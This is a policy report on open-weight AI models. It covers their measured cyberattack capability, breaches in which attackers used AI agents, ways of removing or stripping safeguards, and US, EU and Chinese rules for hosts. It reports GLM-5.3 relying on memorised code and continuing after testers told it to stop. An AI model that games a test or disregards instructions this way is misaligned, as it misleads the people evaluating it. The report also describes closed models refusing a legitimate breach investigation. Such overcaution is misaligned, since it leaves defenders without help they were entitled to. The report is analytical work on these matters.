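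Opponents of restriction argue that it can reduce oversight. Gomes expects people who lose access to turn to unapproved tools, foreign hosts or models on their own machines, where nobody monitors them. As evidence, he cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted NVIDIA chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or knew that employees were using banned AI tools.

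These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions increase misuse overall. Gomes's argument is stronger against limits on published models than against withholding new ones. Users could move to foreign hosts if American ones stopped serving K3, because its weights are public. But if a developer never publishes a model's weights, foreign hosts can't run it, and users can only switch to other available models.

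Another objection to restricting open models is that it could concentrate power. Most countries can't train a frontier model, so open weights are one of their few ways to have a capable AI system that a foreign company can't switch off. Grogan makes the same argument for the US government in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), saying it has more control over a model when it holds the weights than when it depends on a supplier's policies. His paper is polemical and overstates how completely open models had caught up, but this argument doesn't depend on that claim. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say that rules on open models could protect the largest AI companies from competition, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but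 expects restrictions to favour large companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

Others doubt that closed models are safer. In an open letter organised by Microsoft and dated 24 July 2026, 235 companies argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The programmer antirez thinks the first serious AI accident is more likely to happen inside a leading laboratory while it tests an unreleased model. That risk is a good reason to supervise laboratories more closely, but it doesn't make publishing the same model any safer.

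Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models, while NVIDIA and Amazon, which signed the letter, sell the chips and hosting that open-weight models need. Their positions are also closer than the argument suggests. In his July statement, Amodei opposed a ban on open-weight models and said that stopping American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and accepts that these would work only if China took part. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) also argues that open-weight models should face the same review as closed ones.

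Gomes suggests a compromise in which people get subsidised access to models on monitored cloud services, though he prefers open weights combined with checks built into the chips. A developer could also license its weights to several approved hosts without letting the public download them. Customers would still have a choice of price and supplier, and the hosts would have every means of control that a closed operator has. But each host would be another place where the weights could be stolen. Researchers could no longer study the model freely, and a company that wanted to keep its data on its own machines would have to use an older or weaker model.

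## What does the evidence show about attack and defence with open-weight models?

The strongest open-weight models can now complete simulated break-ins and build working attacks on web browsers, though the best closed models do so more reliably. Attackers used such models in a campaign against South Korean banks, and at least one company has used one to investigate an attack on itself. Accounts of the attacks rarely include where the model ran, so they are weak evidence on whether hosts could have stopped the attacks.

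### Tests up to Kimi K3

The UK's AISI measures models' hacking ability in two ways. It gives them 70 short tasks, from ones suited to a technical worker with little security experience to ones for experts with ten years in the field. It also has them attack cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

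GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has more of them. Open-weight models had been 6 to 10 months behind in AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025, so the gap in hacking had narrowed.

Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at the range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far as the others, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Claude.

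CAISI reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own cloud servers. One of its tests was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model receives a flaw and its fix, then earns more points for building more serious attacks. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the points, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview.

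The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the best closed models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, share of points | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench, flaws on which the model achieved the most serious result | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
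| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

K3 never achieved the most serious result on ExploitBench, which is running the attacker's own code on the target. It completed only one attack on the range, but from that the institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Real networks can be harder to attack than the range, which has no active defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms and contains a deliberate route to the target.

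The institutes published these results four days before Moonshot released the weights, so they presumably accessed K3 through Moonshot or a partner with early access. The hosting arrangement limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench.

They also tested the American models at full strength by switching off the filters that ordinary customers of closed models would run into. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. For an attacker without special access, the gap between K3 and the American models was therefore smaller than the gap in their scores.

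### GLM-5.3

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Testers agree that GLM-5.3 is the strongest open-weight model for hacking, but they disagree on how close it comes to closed models.

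| Tester | GLM-5.3's result | Comparison with closed models |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI | Most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks | About four months behind leading US systems |
| Epoch AI | Top open-weight score on its hacking index | 6 to 7 months behind |
| Irregular, a security research firm | Completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once | GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test |
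| Anthropic | 50 successes in 410 attempts on ExploitBench | Claude Mythos Preview had 56 in 410 |

The NIST and Irregular results come from The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, and Epoch AI published its estimate on 16 October. Anthropic's result is the most striking, because in April the company had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to sell openly. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives counts that come to 12.2% for GLM-5.3 and 13.7% for Mythos Preview. The two models are indistinguishable on this test, because the 1.5-percentage-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 2.3 points.

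Anthropic's success rate of 14% for Mythos Preview is hard to reconcile with the UK and US institutes' finding that the best models achieved the most serious result on about half of the same 41 flaws. The testers may have allowed different amounts of work, compared different models or defined success differently. ExploitBench scores are therefore safer to compare within one tester's results than between testers. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and has called for mandatory tests of strong models, which gives it an interest in showing that GLM-5.3 is dangerous, although the result also makes its own restricted model look less exceptional.

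Other results from Anthropic are harder to attribute to the scoring. Using GLM-5.3, its researchers found previously unknown flaws in a browser engine, in wireless and graphics drivers, and in software for network devices. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known browser flaws into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's time, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

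Irregular ran the officially released weights, and GLM-5.3 refused none of its tasks. But Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that when Irregular asked the model to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs, remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined. A model that remembers the original program can notice what the testers changed. That doesn't help with a real undiscovered flaw, which is already in the original, so such a test overstates the model's skill at discovery. Irregular saw closed models use remembered code too. GLM-5.3 also kept reproducing remembered code after the testers had told it not to, which is a concern for defenders who plan to let it work unsupervised.

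In June, before K3 or GLM-5.3 came out, Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) argued that open-weight progress had made the dispute over access to Anthropic's restricted model pointless. K3's results in July suggested that his claim was premature. GLM-5.3 came much closer to proving him right, although closed models had also improved by then.

### Turning Firefox fixes into attacks

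Firefox is open-source, so attackers can read a security fix once its developers publish the code, but users stay vulnerable until the next release reaches them. In an Epoch AI study of 29 October 2026, GLM-5.3 used fixes from this interval to produce working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits were "one-click", which generally means that the victim only has to open a link.

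The $1,000 is the cost per release, not per person attacked, and the total for all six is about $6,000. An exploit for a browser version can work against many people who use that version, until they update.

Anthropic had earlier given Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working exploits from eight of them without help. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counted patches and Epoch counted releases. A release can contain many fixes, and an attacker needs a working exploit from only one of them, so a model that fails on most patches could still produce an attack for every release.

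If Mozilla shortens the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, attackers have less time to use what they learn from the fix. Users who install updates promptly also leave attackers less time. Neither measure depends on who has access to which model.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro before publishing it. It found hacking material and vulnerability research tasks in both mid-training, which comes between pretraining and post-training, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed this material from both stages and kept the general coding work, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

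The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes Moonshot as aiming not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, which was higher than K3 but lower than the 90.5% scored by a similar version trained without the precautions to limit hacking ability.

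The change looks larger when measured by failures. Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% for the unfiltered model to 19% for the filtered one. Both models also scored close to the maximum, so the test had few tasks hard enough to separate them. A harder test might have shown a wider gap.

For an attacker who can try again, though, the loss is small. If each attempt were independent, the filtered model would succeed at least once in two attempts with a probability of:

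1 − 0.19² ≈ 96%

That is better than the unfiltered model's 90.5% on a single attempt. Real failures tend to occur on the same hard tasks, so retrying would help less than this, but retrying takes little effort.

Someone with the weights could also train the missing skill back in. GLM-5.3 shows how much later training can add. It has the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of its gains to further reinforcement learning and artificial training environments, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Retraining a model as large as K3.1 Pro takes money and expertise, so removing the skill probably deters amateurs more than well-funded groups. Removal is still a stronger safeguard than relying on refusals, because an attacker would have to add a skill that the model never learned. Anthropic weakened GLM-5.3's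 refusals while keeping most of its ordinary abilities, Kumari reports.

Moonshot's aim was also modest. If "absolute frontier" includes closed models, the unfiltered version would probably have met that aim too, since K3 had been far behind those models only three months earlier. An attacker who finds K3.1 Pro too weak can also download GLM-5.3. The removal may be most valuable as a precedent, because it shows that a developer can cut some hacking ability while keeping a model competitive at coding. The same method could matter more for a model that would lead the field.

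### The South Korean breaches

From late September to early October 2026, someone broke into several South Korean financial institutions and stole customers' data. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, and Yegaram Savings Bank about 40,000. By 14 October, the country's Financial Services Commission had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records in suspected AI-driven attacks since the start of the month (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

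The security company CrowdStrike traced the attacks it studied to a server running ARTEX, an open-source Chinese tool for testing a network's defences. ARTEX supplies the steps of an attack, and a separate language model directs them. Its main model was DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Anthropic's Claude Code, which can work with other companies' models.

CrowdStrike's report therefore places the tool on the attacker's own server but doesn't establish where the models ran. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* explains that ARTEX connects to external models, so the DeepSeek model could have run on DeepSeek's own service, on a shared host or on another machine under the attacker's control. It is also unknown which model answered some of the attacker's questions. According to reports, the attacker asked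 "Claude" where criminals sell stolen Korean data, but Claude Code can also run with other models.

CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attacker asked for help with a CV that gave an age of 26, but had first entered a birth date that would make the person 19. Mint's *South Korea bank hacks* reports that, in early October, the authorities had not yet established that AI carried out the attacks. CrowdStrike's evidence that the attacker used AI tools is strong, but it doesn't show how many of the 16 firms this person attacked, or whether the attacks would have failed without AI.

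Weak defences contributed. Regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms they had reviewed by 8 October. The commission's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, admitted that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". At Shinhan, the attacker seems to have entered through a system for outside loan brokers rather than the bank's core network.

### Attacks in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan

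Deepwatch, a security company, describes a campaign by suspected Chinese state hackers against governments, supply chains and financial systems in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. The hackers used DeepSeek V4 Pro to plan and Claude Code to carry out the commands. In this case, too, we don't know where the DeepSeek model ran. A state could easily have run it on its own machines.

### The defensive case

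In one case where the place of hosting is known, a defender, Hugging Face, ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Closed models' safeguards had blocked its earlier attempts. Investigating an attack can look much like preparing one, because it involves examining the attacker's commands and code. Self-hosting meant that no outside filter could interrupt the work, and that Hugging Face did not have to send another company the evidence, which in such cases may include passwords and customer data.

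CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 help explain why it was usable for this. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of the ten tasks that simply asked it to develop an exploit. This helps investigators, but it equally helps attackers who don't mention their purpose.

Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Such models could be useful in South Korea, where financial institutions must keep internal systems separate from outside networks. The government is considering loosening this rule so that the institutions can use external AI services for defence. A bank that ran an open-weight model inside its own network might get some of the same help without sending any data out.

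Defenders can also use the lag to repair flaws first, but only if they have access to the best closed models, those models don't refuse the work, and someone installs the repairs. Hugging Face's experience shows that closed models can refuse to help even a legitimate company during an emergency.

### How far this supports controls at hosts

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of an attacker using an open-weight model on a shared host, or of a host stopping such an attacker, but such cases may still occur. A lone criminal who switches among several models would probably find it easier to pay for services than to set up servers for each, so a host might have been able to notice the South Korean attacker. But if the requests went to DeepSeek's own service in China, no American or European host could have seen them.

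If GLM-5.3 costs about as much per token as GLM-5.2 did in AISI's estimate, $1,000 buys around 2.2 billion tokens. That is about 0.005% of what Fireworks processes in a day, so an attacker preparing a browser exploit wouldn't stand out by volume. The host would have to recognise the attack from the content of the prompts. But ARTEX is a security-testing tool, and its prompts resemble those of a company checking its own network. To tell an attacker from such a company, the host would need to know who the customer is and whether the network's owner has agreed to the test, and the text of a prompt can't prove either.

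The evidence therefore gives limited support to controls at hosts. The South Korean attacks seem to have relied on cheap, convenient tools against weak defences, and refusals or identity checks could plausibly slow attackers who work that way. The Hugging Face case shows the harm that crude filters can do. The case for better security at the targets is much stronger, because such security works wherever the model runs. According to AISI, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has already encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and in AI-enhanced defences.

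Investigators could make the evidence more useful with little effort. CrowdStrike found ARTEX's configuration files on the attacker's server. A tool that depends on an external model needs an address for it, so those files may well show which service, if any, was running the model.

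## What do laws require of hosts, and what has been proposed?

On 12 June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer worldwide. Six weeks later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, and no government can switch off the copies people have downloaded since. Governments have instead tried to influence open-weight models through chip exports, public purchasing, commercial contracts and the developer's decision to publish.

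As of early December, no US federal law seems to require a host to check its customers' identities, test a model or filter prompts before selling access to an open-weight model. EU law puts most of its duties on the developer, and China's new rules apply to Chinese exporters. Hosts must still obey general laws, such as sanctions laws.

### The letter of 12 June

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the two models, and it disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before giving foreigners access. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't say why the restrictions were necessary,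 according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

The export controls lasted less than three weeks. The Commerce Department let some "trusted" US organisations use Mythos 5 from 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

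None of this appeared in the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules (Mondaq). Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. He told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the letter's legal basis was weak. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even within the country. But Fable's users send prompts and receive text without seeing the weights. BIS itself explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

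Commerce could answer that users can distil a model from its replies. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software, where giving a foreigner in the US a finished program does not count as an export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the letter on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew the controls.

The letter had worked anyway, because Anthropic controlled access to both models and complied the same evening. When weights are published, the government can't rely on one company to control access and comply. Giving a foreigner the weights themselves is probably a release of technology, according to Harvard Law Review, but the same regulations exempt software that is already widely available. Even if Commerce wrote to every American host of K3, hosts in other countries would continue to offer it.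 Export rules also fit K3 badly because the model is coming into the United States. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) calls putting export controls on imports "puzzling".

### What is in force and what is only proposed

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| US order against DeepSeek, signed 24 July 2026 | In force | Civilian federal agencies |
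| US chip rule, 19 November 2026 | In force; comments due by 18 January 2027 | Chip exporters and foreign data centres |
| US identity checks by cloud companies, January 2024 | Proposed; apparently never made final | US cloud companies |
| House chairmen's 12 recommendations, 20 November 2026 | Not enacted | Congress and federal agencies |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025 | Mainly developers |
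| China's interim export registration, 16 October 2026 | In force | Chinese exporters |
| China's expanded export catalogue, 16 October 2026 | Published as a draft | Chinese exporters |

### The US order against DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security has ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Its secretary, Markwayne Mullin, signed the order on 24 July, and the department published it on 20 October, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). Agencies have 60 days from the date of issue to request an exception. Counted from 24 July, that period ended in September, so agencies presumably received the order before the public did.

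The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). An American host can keep selling access to DeepSeek models to private customers. But civilian agencies can't use the service without an exception, and a software company that relies on it may lose those agencies as customers. National security systems come under separate authorities. The order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so it doesn't apply to Kimi, GLM or Qwen.

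Most of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service rather than copies on American hosts. In its order, the department warns that DeepSeek collects personal data when people create accounts, keeps data on servers in China and could pass it to the Chinese authorities. The department also says the models may contain malware or security flaws, which would matter wherever the models run. But the research it cites found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, not in the models' weights.

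### The chip rule of 19 November

BIS published its new chip rule on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. According to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if they know, or have reason to know, that it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. Linked data centres that operate as one pool count together.

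The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. NVIDIA's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the threshold in H100s is:

12,000,000 / (1,979 × 8) ≈ 760 chips

The H200 is equally fast, and NVIDIA's recipe for K3 uses 32 of them per copy, so a data centre could give Chinese companies enough H200s for about 23 copies of K3 without reaching the limit. The rule targets training and very large services.

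The rule doesn't restrict who may use a model. It doesn't affect an American host that sells K3 to American customers from American data centres. It may affect a host abroad, because BIS also counts computing power that a data centre's customer uses to provide AI models to a Chinese company. For example, a host in Singapore that sold enough K3 inference to Chinese businesses could put its data centre over the threshold.

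Exporters must also obtain a foreign data centre's records of its customer checks, including checks on whether Chinese owners control any customer. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt first. This is the closest thing to a know-your-customer rule now in force for AI computing in the US, but it concerns customers' ownership rather than what they ask a model to do. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

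BIS now also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot used chips in Thailand, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. If such measures work, they will affect hosts mainly by leaving Chinese developers with less computing power to make new models.

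The November rule also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but never covered open-weight models. Commerce had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text was still in the regulations in July 2026, according to Mondaq.

### What US officials and lawmakers have proposed

In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Its main concern was that Chinese companies barred from buying American chips could rent them instead, according to ITPro's *US proposes new 'know-your-customer' restrictions on cloud providers*. The proposal covered services on which customers can run software of their choice, which would have included rented GPUs but probably not a shared endpoint for one fixed model. Jeff Watkins of the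 consultancy XDesign told ITPro that Chinese companies could get around the checks by setting up American intermediaries or using data centres elsewhere. The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule.

The Trump administration has considered and dropped four measures against Chinese models, according to sources in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*:

- In 2025, Commerce considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it.
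- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory that would have discouraged American companies from using the developers' technology.
- The White House considered an executive order under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.
- Commerce circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.

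Officials who wanted to avoid slowing innovation stopped all four. Some of those officials had left by July 2026, and K3's release revived interest in restrictions.

The liability order would have affected hosts most. Nobody can test a model thoroughly enough to guarantee it has no hidden faults, so many hosts would probably have dropped Chinese models rather than accept the risk. War on the Rocks published a more tentative proposal for Congress to extend software liability to the distribution of AI models. The proposal leaves open how much checking a site such as Hugging Face should do and how to divide liability between the site and the developer.

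Putting a developer on the Entity List might not cut off American access to its models, although Axios's source expected it to. Z.ai is already on the list, but Americans can still download its GLM-5.3 model and hosts can still run it. The list restricts what Americans send to a listed company, and downloading a model doesn't involve sending the company anything.

The most detailed current proposals come from Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees that investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* summarizes their 12 recommendations. The chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, extend the DeepSeek restrictions to other developers and remove Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want to bar the use of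 federal cybersecurity grants to buy such models.

The chairmen also propose a standard for identifying a model's origins and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and components inside a product. These would affect hosts' record-keeping and help customers of a renamed model, who often can't tell what it is based on. They also want a national effort to develop American open-weight models, an independent board to investigate serious AI-related cyber incidents, and closer examination of sales of American training data to Chinese laboratories.

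In their foreword, the chairmen compare Chinese models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American telecom carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. The House Homeland Security Committee's report argues that models could be even harder to remove, because adapted copies are hard to trace. The comparison is reasonable for a company that has trained its own product on top of Kimi, as Anysphere did, but much weaker for a customer of a shared endpoint, who can often change models by editing a few settings. Yeni Şafak notes that the investigation did not establish that the three companies' use of Chinese models had caused a cyberattack or a data leak.

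In early September, Congress also advanced a gentler bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). MacCarthy reports that the administration also runs a voluntary safety review for new AI models, which apparently excludes open-weight models.

### Why Kimi K3's licence matters legally

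US law gives the government more power over dealings with a foreign company than over information from abroad. When an American host downloaded Kimi K2 from Hugging Face and sold access to it, the host had no contract with Moonshot and paid it nothing. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, doubts that courts would let the government forbid such hosting. Courts might treat the download as a transfer of information, which American law protects, rather than as a service or a business deal.

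The Berman Amendment is one source of that protection. It prevents the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict "informational materials". The constitutional right to free speech is another source. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an outright ban on freely available models could conflict with that right, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

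K3's licence changes this for larger hosts, which must sign an agreement with Moonshot first. Webster and Xu argue that such an agreement is plainly a transaction, so the US government could use two existing powers against it. The Commerce Department can use its information and communications technology and services (ICTS) programme to block technology transactions that involve companies from "foreign adversary" countries and threaten national security. The government could also put Moonshot on a sanctions list, which would make it illegal for Americans to do business with the company.

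*Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that Commerce could use ICTS to bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or from sending requests to services in China. It cites two precedents. In June 2024 Commerce banned the antivirus software of one company, Russia's Kaspersky, because Russian law could force the company to help the country's intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned a whole category of products, Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars.

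Harrell's doubt would still apply to part of such a ban. The Kaspersky case involved a supplier that kept sending updates to its customers' computers, while a host of GLM-5.2 needs nothing further from Z.ai after the download. A court might therefore uphold a ban on contracts with Moonshot but reject one on running files that are already public, though this is untested.

If the government blocked only the contracts, large American hosts would have to stop serving K3 or break its licence, which Moonshot might find hard to enforce in an American court. Small hosts and companies that run K3 for internal use could continue because they need no agreement, as could hosts of DeepSeek's models, GLM-5.2 and the older Kimi models, whose licences require no contract. Moonshot requires contracts so that it can earn money from other hosts, but this makes its newest models easier to restrict than its rivals'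 models.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Offering a download counts as placing a model on the market. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository is still its provider. By that reasoning, K3's provider is probably Moonshot, not an American host that serves an unchanged copy to customers in France.

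There is an exception for models whose developers clearly exclude the EU. A company that builds such a model into a product and sells that product there becomes the model's provider.

A host can also become a provider by modifying a model. The Commission's test is whether the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The Chinese models with the most training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to an Epoch AI estimate that ChinaTalk (2026) cites, so for those the limit would be about 7 × 10²⁴. Training usually takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Fine-tuning K3 on a billion tokens of a customer's data would therefore take:

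6 × (104 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ ≈ 6 × 10²⁰ operations

That is about 10,000 times too little to make the host a provider. Quantising a model usually takes little or no training, so it wouldn't make the host a provider either. A company that did modify a model enough to become a provider would have duties only for its own modification.

Providers must give regulators technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from the first two duties, but not from the copyright policy or the training data summary.

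The exemption has two limits that matter for the largest models. First, under the Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't count as free and open-source if some commercial users need a separate licence. K3's licence probably doesn't qualify because of its rule for hosts, whereas GLM-5.2's MIT licence does. Second, no model with "systemic risk" is exempt. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the same rule of thumb, K3 would pass that point after about 16 trillion tokens of training. Kimi K2 used 15.5 trillion, so K3 very probably passed it. Its provider would then have to test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

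These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act gave the Commission power to fine providers from 2 August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The delay the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned high-risk AI systems and did not change these dates.

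The Commission can also ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market. That would end access to a closed model, but the Act has no obvious way to make Moonshot recover copies of K3 that hosts already hold.

### China's draft export catalogue

China may soon decide which of its developers' strongest models foreigners can download. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them related to AI, to its list of controlled technologies. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. The ministries allowed a month for comments, but they also introduced a temporary requirement, effective immediately, to register exports of any of the 40 in advance. According to ChinaTalk, no earlier revision of the list had included such a requirement.

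The draft would require a licence to export the weights and private technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

| Condition | How K3 compares |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations of training | Probably well below; it would need about 160 trillion tokens |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Above, at 2.8 trillion |
| Among the world's top ten in mainstream evaluations, on any of several measures | Probably met, since the measures include specialised abilities and amount of use |

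ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model is thought to have reached the first threshold, and that only four had passed the second. The third could cover many more models because rankings differ and the draft doesn't specify which ranking applies.

China's commerce ministry confirmed in a question-and-answer document that the rules don't cover weights that are already public, so hosts that have K3 can keep serving it. It is less clear whether the rules cover future releases. The main triggers for registration are sales of technology, licences to foreigners and foreign takeovers, and uploading a file to a public website doesn't clearly count as any of these. But the ministry can add other triggers, and its form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases, according to ChinaTalk.

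Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro during this interim period, on 4 November, almost three weeks after the registration duty began. If publication counts as an export and the model is above the size threshold, as K3 is, Moonshot would have had to register the release first. Registration is not a licence, and the duty did not prevent publication. The rules exempt anything already public, so developers also have a reason to publish large models before the final list takes effect.

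Private early access may be riskier for developers than publication. Moonshot let selected partners test K3 before it published the weights. Giving a foreign host unpublished weights under a contract looks much more like a licence to a foreigner than publishing them does, so the new rules could give hosts less time to prepare for a release.

The Chinese government seems to want to control exports of AI models while still allowing open releases. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy under which developers could release basic models freely, would need a security review to release frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive models in China. Open weights help China make up for its shortage of computing power, so the government has a reason not to restrict most open models. The policy places no duties on foreign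 hosts, but it could leave them without the next generation of Chinese models.

### The case for keeping open weights legal

The July letter that Microsoft organised is the main statement of the industry's case. Counts of its signatories differ because they kept joining. CBS News counted more than 70 companies, *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* counted 179, and Willison counted 235. The companies ask for continued access to open models that are already available worldwide, with "proportionate safeguards". They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that more people can find flaws in a model they can examine. They also say that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" (Microsoft, 2026).

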